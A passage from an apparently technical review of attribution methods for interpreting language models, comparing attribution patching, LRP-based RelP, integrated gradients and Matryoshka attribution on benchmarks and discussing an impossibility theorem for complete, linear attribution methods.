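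Attribution patching approximates all these effects with two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies the change in each component's activation by a gradient:

estimated effect = (n_patch − n_original) · G

Here n is the component's activation and G is the derivative of the output with respect to it, on the original prompt. *RelP* replaces G with LRP's modified gradient M:

estimated effect = (n_patch − n_original) · M

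The number of passes stays the same. Neel Nanda, who introduced attribution patching, co-wrote the paper, so the team included an expert on the gradient method.

The main test used 100 pairs of prompts. The first prompt in each pair is a text such as "Then, Tom and Anna went to the shop. Tom gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Anna". The second swaps the roles of the two names. The output to explain is the difference between the logits of the two names. The table shows the correlation of each estimate with activation patching over these pairs. The residual stream is the vector to which each block adds its result.

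| Model | Residual stream, gradient | Residual stream, LRP | Attention, gradient | Attention, LRP | Feed-forward, gradient | Feed-forward, LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
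| Pythia-410M | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

LRP's factors gave the better estimate in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception was attention in GPT-2 small, where both correlations were at least 0.96. The gains were largest for the feed-forward blocks and small for attention in most models. On Qwen2-7B, the largest model, LRP still gave better estimates, but none of its correlations exceeded 0.63. The high correlations on the smaller models may not hold for much larger ones, though one model is not enough to show that the method gets worse with size.

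*RelP* did not test its rules separately, so its results don't show how much of the gain came from avoiding the derivative of GELU or SiLU. It used the identity rule for those activations, but it also held the normalisation divisors constant and, for Qwen2 and Gemma2, split the relevance of gates equally. Normalisation is a likely reason for the gradient's failures on the residual stream, since gradient times input loses nearly all its total at the normalisation layers. *RelP* kept the ordinary derivatives inside attention, which may be why attention improved least.

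LRP's factors have an advantage over the gradient only for some sizes of change. They are average slopes from zero, so they predict the effect of small changes poorly, as the tanh network showed. The relevant slope here is the average between the two prompts. DeepLIFT would use that slope if the second prompt were its baseline, but *RelP* does not include this version in its comparison.

IG appears in a second experiment, on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. The aim was to find a circuit, a small set of internal components that accounts for the behaviour. A circuit's faithfulness was

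(L_circuit − L_none) / (L_model − L_none)

where L is the difference between the probabilities of the two verb forms, and L_none is its value when every component outputs only its average activation. RelP and IG found circuits of comparable faithfulness, with RelP somewhat ahead when the components were individual neurons. IG used ten steps, so RelP got these results with far less computation. This is one small model on one task, however, and the result does not show that the two methods are equivalent elsewhere.

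Jantsch and colleagues compared LTP with exact activation patching for all 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 200 prompts of the same two-name type. The correlation was 0.80, and the two methods shared 14 of their 20 highest-ranked heads. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, but about 900 heads had almost no effect, so their order was mostly noise. Among the heads with a real effect, the rank correlation was 0.905 and the signs always agreed. This makes it less likely that LTP's good removal results were artefacts of the zero vectors, at least for attention heads.

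In the LTP paper's own removal tests on heads and neurons, LTP scored 123.5 on Known 1000 and attribution patching scored 81.4. On the two-name prompts, LTP scored 86.9 and attribution patching 84.4, but a simple ranking of attention heads by the size of their activations scored highest, at 92.9. On GPT-2 large, attribution patching recovered more of the output overall than LTP did.

How relevance is split in gated layers can affect scores more than such gaps between methods. On the two-name prompts, LTP's score rose from 87.7 to 153.4 when the share sent to the ungated factor u fell from 50% to 10%. A benchmark that tunes these shares for LRP but uses default settings for its competitors could therefore give LRP a large and misleading lead.

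### A method trained for the test

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports better results than LRP with a method that learns a score for each component through training. At every training step, the method picks a random number k, keeps roughly the k highest-scoring components, and replaces the activations of the others with those from a second prompt. It then adjusts the scores so that the remaining components produce the original behaviour more strongly. After many steps, the scores give an order in which to keep components.

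Matryoshka attribution significantly outperformed every baseline tested on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, including AttnLRP, integrated gradients and gradient times input. This held both for whole components and for the connections between them. The benchmark covers four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B, and tasks such as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. It keeps the highest-ranked components, replaces the rest and measures how much of the original logit difference remains.

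The result shows that AttnLRP does not find the best subset of components, but the methods were solving different problems. Matryoshka attribution produces one ranking for a whole task, after training on many examples with direct feedback on a measure close to the benchmark's own. AttnLRP calculates its scores for a single prompt in one backward pass, without such feedback.

The benchmark's main score also rises when the selected components exaggerate the model's behaviour instead of reproducing it accurately. A score of zero means that none of the original logit difference remains, and a set of components that reproduced it exactly at every size would score about 1. On the official leaderboard, Matryoshka attribution scored 5.6 and the unnamed runner-up 1.95. The components that Matryoshka attribution keeps therefore produce, on average, a logit difference several times larger than the full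 model's, presumably because the method discards components that oppose the behaviour.

Arora and colleagues recognise that this score has no upper limit and that large subsets dominate it. Even a random order gets about 0.25 from the last part of the curve. They therefore add a measure that records only whether the original answer still has a higher logit than the alternative, and that gives small subsets more weight. They report strong results on this measure as well.

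Their method is also mathematically related to the older ones. The gradient at its first training step is a form of gradient times input, and the scores after one step of simple gradient descent are, on average, a form of integrated gradients. Later steps can correct these estimates by testing the components together.

### Earlier benchmarks

Removal tests began with images. Bach and colleagues used one in 2015, and Samek and colleagues (2017) developed it into a general procedure that perturbs small regions of a photograph in order of relevance. They found that LRP ranked regions better than gradient sensitivity did, but the comparison did not include IG. Later work applied the procedure to words and tokens.

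Arras and others (2022) introduced CLEVR-XAI, the set of questions about computer-generated scenes on which the z⁺ rule did well. They also showed that the baseline can greatly affect IG's results and that zero may be a poor choice. A single IG score in a benchmark may therefore reflect the baseline more than the method.

For transformers, new methods have repeatedly ranked first in the papers that introduced them. CP-LRP ranked first in Ali and colleagues' 2022 paper, ALTI-Logit in the 2023 paper that introduced it, and AttnLRP in Achtibat and colleagues' 2024 paper. When Arras and colleagues compared the three methods in one benchmark, the ranking depended on the model. The ranking of CP-LRP and AttnLRP also varies with the data, as in You and colleagues' comparison with leave-one-out.

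### The impossibility theorem

A method can do well on all these benchmarks and still be useless for some questions about a model. Bilodeau and others proved a theorem to this effect in 2024 for methods that satisfy completeness (the scores add up to the change in the output from the baseline) and linearity (the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of the two models' scores), two of the axioms discussed for IG. According to Arora and colleagues' summary, such a method may do no better than chance at inferring how the model responds to local changes in the input.

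Two models with a single input show the main difficulty:

F(x) = 2·tanh(2x) − tanh(x)

H(x) = 1.166·x

Models F and H both output 0 at x = 0 and about 1.166 at x = 1. With a zero baseline, a complete method must give x a score of 1.166 in both models, because no other feature can receive any of it. But when x rises from 1 to 1.1, F falls by 0.015 and H rises by 0.117. Because the score is the same for both models, it can't show whether increasing x raises or lowers the output, whereas the derivatives at x = 1 (−0.137 for F and 1.166 for H) can.

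With several inputs, completeness fixes only the sum of the scores, but by linearity the same problem arises for individual features. If one model adds F(x₁) and another adds H(x₁) to the same function of the other inputs, IG again gives x₁ the same score in both.

IG meets both conditions. It is complete for continuous models, and it is linear because derivatives and averages are linear. Each LRP rule must be checked separately. LRP depends on how a network is built, so the natural test of linearity is to place two networks side by side and add an output neuron that computes *a* times the first output plus *b* times the second.

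Under the epsilon rule with a negligible ε, the first network then starts with *a* times its usual relevance and the second with *b* times. Each factor multiplies every later message in its network, so the final scores are the weighted sum that linearity requires. The rule is also complete for a zero baseline if the network has no biases and its activation functions satisfy f(0) = 0. Bias-free tanh networks meet both conditions, and LRP gives x a score of 1.166 in both F and H.

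Other LRP rules break at least one condition:

| Rule | Complete, with a zero baseline | Linear for networks side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon, no biases and f(0) = 0 | yes | yes |
| Epsilon, with biases | not in general | yes |
| z⁺, no biases and f(0) = 0 | yes | no |
| AttnLRP | no, because softmax absorbs relevance | yes, if the output neuron uses the epsilon rule |

The z⁺ rule fails the linearity test when the two networks' outputs have opposite signs. If the outputs are 3 and −1, the networks should start with relevances of 3 and −1, but the z⁺ rule gives them 2 and 0. CP-LRP meets both conditions in a transformer without biases if it uses the epsilon and identity rules and the stabilizers are negligible.

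A method that violates one of the theorem's conditions is not necessarily reliable. The theorem as stated does not cover the z⁺ rule, but the rule also gives x a score of 1.166 in both F and H, because conservation alone forces this result when there is only one input. The theorem does not cover Matryoshka attribution either, because that method produces a ranking, which stays the same when a constant is added to every score. Arora and colleagues add that Bilodeau and others recommended optimising directly for the task of interest, as Matryoshka attribution does.

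The theorem also requires a class of models that contains pairs such as F and H, whose outputs agree at the input and the baseline but whose slopes differ. On a ReLU network without biases, the epsilon rule is complete and linear, but it equals gradient times input. Dividing each score by its input, if that input is non-zero, therefore gives the exact local slope, so the scores can be used to find the effect of a small change.

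The theorem proves that such failures are possible, but not how often they occur in trained networks. It is consistent with the good results of LRP and IG in removal tests, because those tests usually make large changes to the input. A high score in them is therefore no reason to use a complete attribution to predict the effect of a small change. The plain gradient measures that effect more directly.
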